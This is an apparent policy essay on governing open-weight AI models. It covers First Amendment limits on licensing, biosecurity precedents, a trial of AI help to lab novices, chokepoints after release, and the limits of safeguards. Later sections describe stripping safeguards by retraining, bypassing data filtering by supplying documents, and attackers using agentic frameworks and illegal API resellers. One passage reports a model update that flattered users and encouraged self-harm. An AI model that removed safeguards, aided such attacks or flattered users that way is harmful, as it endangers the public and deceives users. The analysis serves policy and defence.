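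This argument assumes that a model's output deserves some protection, which is disputed. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that letting the government decide what AI may say would be worse. The law professor Alexander Tsesis objects that language models lack the intentions and consciousness of human speakers, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026). Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, without giving the model any rights of its own.

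Readers also have First Amendment rights, which could matter for Chinese models. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it, because the law burdened the people who wanted to read it. Moonshot, which posts its models from Beijing, probably cannot invoke the First Amendment itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no such rights. But an American who wants to download Moonshot's K3 could rely on *Lamont*, and the government would answer that K3 is more like an imported machine than a pamphlet.

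The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) represented Bernstein in the 1990s and still maintains that code is speech. In June 2026 it applied that principle to AI models when it criticised the Trump administration's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. EFF argues that people need good software to communicate freely, and that officials can easily abuse export controls when there are no clear and fair standards. It accepts that serious cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited regulation.

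EFF is right to worry about official discretion, which also troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. But EFF makes the old cases sound more decisive than they were. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion, and the Second Circuit upheld the restriction in *Corley*. EFF's criticism also does not directly resolve whether people may post weights, because the dispute was over who could use Anthropic's hosted models.

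EFF also describes a case in which the First Amendment might limit officials even if weights are not speech. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred government contractors from dealing with it. EFF and Anthropic's other supporters argued that the Pentagon was retaliating for the company's public refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. A court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. An agency that refused a licence because a developer had criticised the president would invite a similar lawsuit.

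### Requiring permission before release

American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties after publication. A newspaper that prints a libel may have to pay damages, but a judge will rarely forbid publication. After publication, a court can look at the actual words and harm, whereas a censor has to predict the harm, and the public may never find out what the censor suppressed.

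This preference assumes that a later penalty will usually be enough. A newspaper can print a correction and compensate the person it libelled. Neither remedy would do much after someone used published weights to help start a pandemic.

Courts do allow exceptions to the protection of speech. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed the government to stop them only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a trial judge found the danger great enough to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ban.

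Mark and Scher's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* uses these cases to compare two policies, classifying AI research and licensing the release of models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, describes the analysis as a starting point.

Under classification, the government could forbid a researcher from publishing, for example, a much cheaper way to train a model. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat that as a classic prior restraint, since academic papers are plainly speech. The government would then have to meet a standard like Stewart's. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that it could, because AI had not yet been shown to cause comparable destruction. The break-in at Hugging Face the following summer strengthened the evidence that AI can cause harm, but it would not show that publishing a particular paper would cause immediate and irreparable damage.

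Licensing would stand a better chance. Mark and Scher call it an administrative prior restraint, which courts may accept if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

If weights are speech, courts would almost certainly strike down a law that let an agency reject any model "contrary to the national interest" and take as long as it liked to decide. Congress could instead name the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal, give the agency 60 days to decide, and let the developer appeal to a judge.

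The burden of proof is harder to reconcile with what supporters of release control want. Amodei's comparison with aircraft implies that a developer should show that a model is safe before releasing it, as does the kind of safety case that Özcan and colleagues describe. If the government must instead prove that a model is dangerous, it would have to allow the release of a model whose risks nobody understands.

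Deadlines raise a similar problem. The Supreme Court developed some of these safeguards in 1965 for film censorship boards, which had to license a film promptly or go to court to stop it. Under a similar rule, an AI agency that fell behind on testing could end up allowing a release that nobody could reverse. Congress could reduce that risk by funding enough evaluators and requiring developers to submit models early.

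Some licensing laws do not need the full set of safeguards because they do not depend on what people say. For example, a city may require permits for large gatherings in a park, as long as its standards are clear enough for a judge to review. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network also seems neutral, but a test of whether it gives instructions for making a biological weapon is less clearly so, because evaluators have to judge the content of its answers. Mark and Scher warn that a court might apply strict scrutiny to the second kind of test.

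Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. They see unlicensed open weights as similar, since dangerous groups could use them to make up for a lack of resources. The comparison has a weakness, because the law in *Holder* covered help given to particular groups and did not restrict independent speech, while a developer who posts weights offers them to everyone.

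Lawmakers cannot avoid the First Amendment completely by choosing weaker rules. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may also violate it. The objection to these laws is that they force companies to speak. California is an early test case.

Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, even though it is uncertain whether weights are protected speech. Mark and Scher similarly advise policymakers to assume a high level of protection. This is sensible because a court might decide the question years after the system began. If Congress had left out the safeguards and the court ruled that weights are speech, it could strike down the licensing requirement. Developers could then post every model that the agency had held back before Congress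 could pass a replacement.

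## Whether anything still stands between published knowledge and harm

Published biology would rarely meet Justice Stewart's test of certain and immediate harm, because someone who reads how a virus spreads still needs skill, materials and a laboratory to make one. American policy on dangerous research has relied on this gap between knowledge and ability for decades. AI could narrow it by teaching people laboratory skills or by designing organisms for them. In computer security, the gap has always been small.

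### Secret or free

In the early 1980s the American government was trying to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet Union, and universities feared that the controls would spread to ordinary research. President Ronald Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which established the policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted" (White House, 1985). If national security required control, officials would classify the work, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Security Decision Directive 189*. In principle, scientists would not need permission to publish unclassified research. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the wording contained a loophole.

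The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic or applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly", as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. The definition depends on whether such results are normally published, not on how dangerous they are. A university's study of a deadly virus qualifies if universities normally publish such studies, even if the findings are alarming.

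Open weights fit this definition awkwardly. Moonshot published Kimi K3 for anyone to study, but built it as a commercial product. The directive would not protect K3 anyway, because it covers only federally funded research. Officials also could not easily classify a private American company's weights, since they can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

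After the anthrax attacks of 2001, biologists added a middle option between keeping research secret and leaving it unrestricted. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, identified seven types of risky experiment, including making a pathogen more lethal and making a vaccine useless. Under its proposal, scientists would have needed approval for such work from the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 American institutions. The report also proposed a national advisory board and left decisions about publication to scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*.

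In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a National Academies committee preferred regular contact between scientists and government to bans on whole areas of research, partly because research on defending against biological weapons was likely to raise the hardest cases. The report's main contribution was to move review from the finished manuscript to the proposed experiment. A review committee can ask for changes before an experiment is done, whereas an editor with a finished paper can only publish it, cut it or refuse it. The committee also conceded that regulating only American researchers would achieve little, since the tools were already widespread. Opponents of release controls now make the same argument about American rules, pointing to Chinese models.

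### The bird flu papers

The system's hardest test came in 2011 and involved H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted a paper to Science and Kawaoka one to Nature.

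American officials turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the kind of board the Fink report had proposed. In December 2011 its members unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full. They wanted the authors to remove the details others would need to repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board mainly feared deliberate misuse and thought the benefits too small to justify the risk. The board also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the experiments.

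*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes Fouchier's reply that terrorists had much easier options than genetically modifying bird flu. This argument about skill was reasonable for amateurs but much weaker for a state weapons programme or a trained virologist with a grudge, and it did not cover accidents.

The board soon changed its mind. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended full publication, and at the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. According to the NSABB (2012), its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. They had seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also judged that the revised papers would not "immediately enable misuse".

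The board's general rule was to let scientists publish unless others could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and immediate risk". Even an expert would need months of laboratory work to act on a flu paper, so the risk is rarely immediate and the paper will nearly always pass. The rule gives little guidance on a danger that is serious but slow, and a third of the members were still unwilling to publish Fouchier's methods.

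The Dutch government could use export law, a stronger tool than advice. The European Union's export rules cover technology for producing certain listed pathogens, including highly dangerous H5 flu viruses, and count emailing that technology to someone outside the EU as an export. Officials therefore told Fouchier to get a licence before sending the manuscript to Science, an American journal (Enemark 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). No European government had ever required one for a paper. Fouchier at first planned to publish without it, and a ministry spokeswoman warned of up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and Science published the paper.

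Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. The EU rules exempt "basic scientific research", and Fouchier said the work qualified. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that the court read the exemptions strictly and held that scientists could not decide for themselves what counted as basic research. An appeals court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing left to sue over. No surviving judgment settles whether a government may demand an export licence for a scientific paper of this kind.

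Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics, discussed the outcome in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He thought that scientists would still have to ask for a licence, or go to court before applying for one. He also noticed that Fouchier called the work fundamental in the legal dispute but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Both descriptions were probably true, since much of modern biology is both basic and applied. An exemption that depends on the distinction gives researchers a reason to pick whichever label helps them.

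Van der Bruggen pointed out that a Dutch scientist who published in a Dutch journal might formally have needed no licence, even though readers around the world could have seen the paper online within minutes.

Enemark complains that the Dutch government could only censor the paper or let everyone read it. He suggests a licence for "targeted export", which would let selected scientists and health officials receive the findings. Özcan and colleagues' restricted downloads would do much the same for weights, and both schemes depend on every recipient keeping the material private. A few pages of methods that interest a hundred specialists are probably easier to keep secret than a model that thousands of companies want to use, and a leaked model is more immediately useful than a leaked method.

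### American rules since 2024

In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) merged its earlier policies into one covering federally funded work on dangerous pathogens and toxins, including research expected to make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The new policy was due to take effect a year later. It did not cover computer models, but it encouraged institutions to voluntarily oversee any research that could produce a model "directly enabling the design" of such a pathogen or of a new biological agent. Where appropriate, they were to consider how to share the results and datasets responsibly.

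On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy would have taken effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful. It does not mention AI or computer models. It gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

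On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) finally approved a policy that bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. An independent body reviews borderline proposals, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science money for up to five years. The seven outcomes that define the banned research closely resemble the Fink report's list, but the Fink committee wanted such experiments reviewed, while the new policy generally refuses to fund them.

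Purely computational research, in contrast, "is not prohibited", even if scientists use it to design new biological agents. The exception is work involving an "entity of concern", meaning a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a risk. The policy does apply to proposals to make the designed agent in a laboratory. A White House group will monitor developments at the intersection of AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described this as an attempt to separate high-risk research from purely technical studies.

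| American policy | What it covers | Computer models |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy, since replaced | Federally funded research on dangerous pathogens and toxins | Outside its scope; voluntary oversight encouraged |
| May 2025 order | Funding of gain-of-function and some foreign research | No mention |
| July 2026 policy | Federal ban on funding the most dangerous research; review of borderline cases | Allowed unless an entity of concern takes part; a White House group monitors |

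A scientist with a federal grant is now allowed to design a more dangerous virus on a computer but not to build it. Drawing the line there is sensible if building the virus remains difficult and the people who could do it depend on federal money. But the scientist is also allowed to publish the design software, and somebody without federal funding could do the laboratory work.

The policy is also lenient on publication. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary, says the policy is not intended to impede researchers who want to publish. Journals "could consider" reviewing worrying papers more strictly. Critics have focused on the restrictions on research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts said these might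 leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

All of these policies work mainly through grants. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The partial exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. American law therefore regulates physical pathogens much more strictly than knowledge about them. A private AI company that takes no federal money for biology can train a model on virology papers and post the weights without coming under any of these rules.

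### A trial with 153 novices

Whether that is dangerous depends on how much a model helps someone working in a lab. AI models score well on written tests of virology, sometimes better than experts, but a written test cannot show whether a beginner can keep cells alive in a dish. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in practice in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

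The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory for four hours a day and worked on five tasks, which together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in the general use of AI models. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

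The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), so AI gave no detectable advantage.

The secondary results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

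In the logs, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for a task that involved assembling DNA, and beginners could not tell. This helps explain why the effect was not larger. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group found the models less useful by the end of the trial than near the beginning, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

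The main result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The internet group's actual rate was 6.6 percent, and the true rate with AI could plausibly have been between roughly a quarter of that and 2.6 times that, or about 1.6 to 17 percent. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

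More than half of the beginners in the internet group learned to grow human cells without AI or a teacher. Experts had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it by watching someone experienced. Five people completed all the core tasks. Some of the skill barrier that policy relies on was therefore lower than experts believed, even without AI, though the other tasks remained very hard.

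The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which made the job easier than it would be outside the trial. But the trial may understate what AI can do now, because most of it took place before OpenAI released GPT-5, and developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, particularly if someone connects a model to equipment that automates laboratory work.

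This makes it hard to base release decisions on evidence. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, but by then the tested models were no longer the best available. Written tests take hours, but they seem to exaggerate how much a model helps beginners. A regulator who must decide within 60 days will have to rely mostly on written tests, perhaps corrected by what slower trials found about earlier models.

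Governments can also intervene at the steps that AI cannot perform. Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence will usually need to order DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Nextgov reported that in June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others signed a letter asking lawmakers to make such screening compulsory. They warned that AI could "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them. In his 2025 order, Trump had told officials to revise a framework that encourages screening. The order also required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that follow the framework, but private buyers can still look for a company that doesn't.

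Compulsory screening fits Jeremy Howard's view that the law should restrict dangerous materials and not models. It is useful whatever one thinks of open weights, because it also works against an attacker who uses a textbook instead of a model. It would be less reliable against a new sequence that resembles no known pathogen.

### Biological design models and their data

Design models that generate new DNA or protein sequences already exist. They learn from DNA or proteins much as a language model learns from text, and biologists use them to look for drugs and enzymes. A chatbot's main danger in biology is that it may help beginners do what experts already can. A design model is more likely to help experts do something new, since a beginner would not know how to build or test its designs. Hong and colleagues' trial of beginners with chatbots therefore provides very little evidence about the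 risk from design models.

Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its open-weight model Evo 2 on DNA from across the living world but excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. A model that has never seen such viruses should be bad at designing them. This is a sturdier safeguard than training a model to refuse, because a user who removes a refusal regains access to knowledge the model already has. But someone with the weights can train the model on the missing sequences, many of which are in public databases.

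For that reason, some biosecurity researchers want to restrict data instead of weights. They would sort information about pathogens into levels by how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities, with tighter limits on access at each higher level. They would also set rules for new data before anyone publishes it. They argue that computing power and programming skill are now easy to get, but a model cannot learn the effects of thousands of mutations if nobody has measured them or if access to the measurements is restricted.

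Restricting data would let developers keep publishing models, and it could work even against a developer in another country if the data had never been public. It would not affect sequences that people have already copied. It also moves the restriction back onto scientific knowledge. In 2012, flu researchers said health officials needed something close to a table that links mutations to their effects. In the United States, a law against publishing such a table would probably face a harder First Amendment challenge than a law against publishing weights, because scientists can read the table.

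The 2024 policy had at least asked institutions to think about how they shared such datasets. Journals face similar questions about papers on design models, and in April 2025 the National Academies brought together 250 people from government, industry, universities and scientific publishing to discuss these questions.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Keeping dangerous findings secret can also hurt people trying to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. They consider only security, not the wider benefits of open science.

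How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and how much work it leaves them. Publication helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where people can apply a discovery but could not make it themselves. A paper with a general insight leaves a great deal of work, while code, trained models and easy-to-use tools leave progressively less.

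Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain attack. Ten could work out the method themselves, another 40 could follow a paper, and 300 more could succeed only with a working tool. Publishing the paper helps 40 people, and publishing the tool helps 340. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the main difference between weights and a paper is that weights also help people with less skill. In biology this extra help may be small so far, if Hong and colleagues' results are a guide, because an attacker needs a laboratory as well as the model.

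Defenders benefit from a publication if it tells them something they did not know, if a good defence exists, and if they can spread it easily. Software flaws generally meet all three conditions. A company can often write a fix within weeks and send it automatically to everyone who uses the program. In biology, a good defence can be much harder to find. Decades of published research on HIV have not produced a vaccine. In physical security, a defence can be hard to spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

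Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to an early argument over weights. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce fake news and reviews. It called this "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software company before they publish a flaw. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

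The practice of delaying publication comes from computer security, where a month's delay gives a company time to fix a software flaw. No update can make readers immune to convincing fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security. They were writing about much weaker models, and GPT-2 did not cause the flood of disinformation some people feared. But their question about which defence a delay makes possible still applies to each new release.

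Shevlane and Dafoe also reject researchers' common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The FRONTIER Act's limit on arguments about marginal risk follows the same logic. But Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is better advice for a scientific community than for a government. American officials can't decide for Moonshot, so they have to take K3's availability as a given.

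### Attacks that need no laboratory

Computer attacks don't face the practical barriers that biological attacks do. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face needed no ingredients, cultures or laboratory skills. Under the rule that the American advisory board applied to the bird flu papers, the weights of a model with such abilities would be much harder to approve than either paper, because people could misuse them directly and soon.

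The defence is also faster, for the reasons Shevlane and Dafoe give. Suppose a new open model finds a flaw in software that 10,000 organisations use, and the software's maker releases a fix within two weeks. If 95 percent of them install it automatically, 500 remain exposed. Those are likely to include hospitals and small utilities with old equipment that is too risky to switch off, and attackers can use the same model to search for them.

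A safety test that treats "dangerous capabilities" as one category will miss these differences. For computer attacks, evaluators can give the model a realistic network and watch what it does, which comes close to measuring the harm itself. A few weeks' warning before the weights become public would also help defenders a great deal, because they could fix the flaws the model finds. For biology, a few weeks would hardly help anyone make a vaccine. It is better to control the DNA, pathogens and equipment that an attacker still needs, and to withhold weights only if a model turns out to replace much of the skill an attacker needs.

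## Whether use can be governed after weights are public

A developer who has posted a model's weights cannot control what happens to the copies, but other people sometimes can. Before a downloaded model does any harm, someone has to host the file, supply a computer powerful enough to run it, and connect it to a network or a piece of equipment. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The same is true of other laws, because to enforce a rule on use, a government needs someone who can see the misuse, or at least the user, and who has to obey the law.

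### From the download to the harm

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the sites that host model weights and the companies that deploy models the "main remaining levers" after release. For example, a gang that wants to break into a clinic's network and demand a ransom first needs the weights, which it will probably get from a site such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. Tse and Galeev work at the safety organisation Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

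A host site can take a model down, ask people to identify themselves before they download it, or refuse to carry versions altered for harmful purposes. Of these measures, refusing altered versions does the most to hinder unskilled users. Tse and colleagues point out that one expert team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then run without special skill. An opinion piece in Transformer reported thousands of such versions on Hugging Face, including hundreds based on gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025.

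Whether a site can find the dangerous versions depends partly on the cost of testing. Özcan and colleagues reported more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. If a quick test takes an hour on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, testing them all would cost $400,000, which a large site could afford. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a realistic test also has to measure what people could make each model do by altering it. If that takes a day per model, testing them all would cost $9.6 million, and the total would grow as people upload new ones.

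An American law could bind Hugging Face, but it would be much harder to enforce against ModelScope, and it could not stop strangers from sharing the file with each other. Takedowns would mainly affect businesses and casual users, and might delay the gang by only a few hours.

Next, the gang needs a computer, which for a model as large as Kimi K3 will probably be a rented server. Tse and colleagues think misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups because running and altering them takes so much computing power and expertise. The cloud company that rents out the server will have a customer name and payment details, though both may be false. It does not normally monitor what customers do on a whole server they rent, whereas a company that sells answers from its own copy of K3 can see the prompts and close the account.

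The US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. It never put the rule into force, and President Trump later revoked the order behind it. The rule also would not have covered customers who only ran a finished model.

Export controls probably work best on hardware. Only a few companies make the most advanced processors, and customs officers can stop shipments at a border. Controls on chips can limit how many foreign users run a model of K3's size, even though nobody can take back the weights. These controls don't stop all access, however. According to Stout, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2026 that Moonshot had relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers. Chip controls also do nothing about a small model on a laptop or an attacker who is already in the United States. An essay in Just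 Security predicts that controls on open models themselves would be porous, and recommends that policymakers instead assess each model's risks and then choose how to release it.

Chip makers might one day be able to do more, because researchers are working on ways to encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved hardware or after someone authorises it. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. Casper and colleagues also note that a model locked this way is not open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run it independently.

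The gang also needs a program that connects the model to the clinic's network. Companies that make lawful apps are easy to regulate, since they have customers and a reputation. They can put filters around an open model, which help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Tse and colleagues explain that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company takes on the duties of a model provider if it changes a model enough to significantly alter its capabilities or risks. These measures don't affect a gang that writes its own program or downloads one.

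App makers also have to repair faults that somebody else introduced. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss, whose weights are public. Each app maker would have had to notice the problem and install a correction. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month.

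Someone planning a biological attack would face one more check, because a company that sells DNA can examine the order whichever model the customer used. The gang attacking the clinic has no such supplier, so the next people who can stop it are the clinic's staff. A government cannot easily make the gang obey the law, but it can require the clinic to install security updates and inspect whether it has. The Transformer piece recommends stronger cybersecurity standards of this kind for critical infrastructure.

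The police usually act after the harm is done, and their work may be getting harder. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), security analysts say that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, so investigators can no longer recognise a group by its tools. Researchers have developed methods for tracing an altered model to the published model it came from. A determined user can defeat these methods, and even a perfect match would not identify the group that used the model.

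### Safeguards that stay in the file

Enforcement after release would matter less if a model's safeguards stayed in place, but at present users can usually remove them with further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so a release can make hosted services less safe.

According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of stronger safeguards often say that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers test the best of these safeguards, they last only several hundred steps. A regulator who accepted the developer's own figure could therefore overestimate a safeguard's durability by a factor of ten or more.

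Safeguards have been hard to compare, partly because each research group has used its own attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of attack. This makes comparison easier, though someone may still invent an attack that the set doesn't include.

OpenAI's researchers assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards from gpt-oss, so before its release in 2025 they trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and compared them with other open and closed models. The altered versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, they might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI decided that this was not a substantial increase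 in danger and released the weights.

This is the kind of evidence a licensing agency would want, and it led to a release rather than a ban. But OpenAI judged its own model by its own standard. It also compared gpt-oss with models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about a more capable model today. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

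The most durable safeguard so far is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did for Evo 2. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which shares several authors with the 2026 survey. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data from which text related to biological threats had been filtered out. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million fragments of text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

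The method has several limits:

- A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers supplied a relevant textbook or paper with the question. An attacker who has the right documents therefore gets around much of the protection.
- The filter also removed many harmless documents.
- The models had about one four-hundredth as many weights as K3, and nobody knows whether larger models need much stricter filtering.
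- OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective, so the details seem to matter a great deal.

Even resistance to thousands of retraining steps may be cheap to overcome. Casper and colleagues estimate that retraining on that scale might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training material may be harder, so access to scientific data again matters.

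Filtering training data seems to work best when developers can leave out a whole field of science. It works less well for narrow topics or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking is particularly difficult to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering is the most promising safeguard for open weights, but it is least certain to help against computer attacks, for which people are already using open models.

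Tse and colleagues describe a newer idea of training a model so that certain abilities sit in a separate part of it. The developer could then host the complete model and publish the weights without that part. Researchers have so far shown this only on a small scale. If it worked on large models, a regulator would no longer have to choose between allowing a release and forbidding it.

### What people have done with open models

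Synthetic child sexual abuse material is among the clearest harms, and Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. Many countries already punish people who make or possess it. But people can make it privately at home, and the children depicted have no defence comparable to a security update. Enforcement is left mainly to host sites and the police, who cannot recall the generators.

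The best recent evidence on computer attacks comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In an earlier forecast for the years to 2027, the NCSC expected most attackers to adapt commercial and open-source models, and only the most capable states to make full use of AI in advanced operations. On 24 November 2026, three of its officials published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

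The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model carry out an attack step by step. Security professionals designed these frameworks to test their clients' defences. Attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), one framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

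Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attacker who named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it where or how to look. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a common kind of flaw. Loui also said that older open models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many groups, and that their safeguards are easy to overcome.

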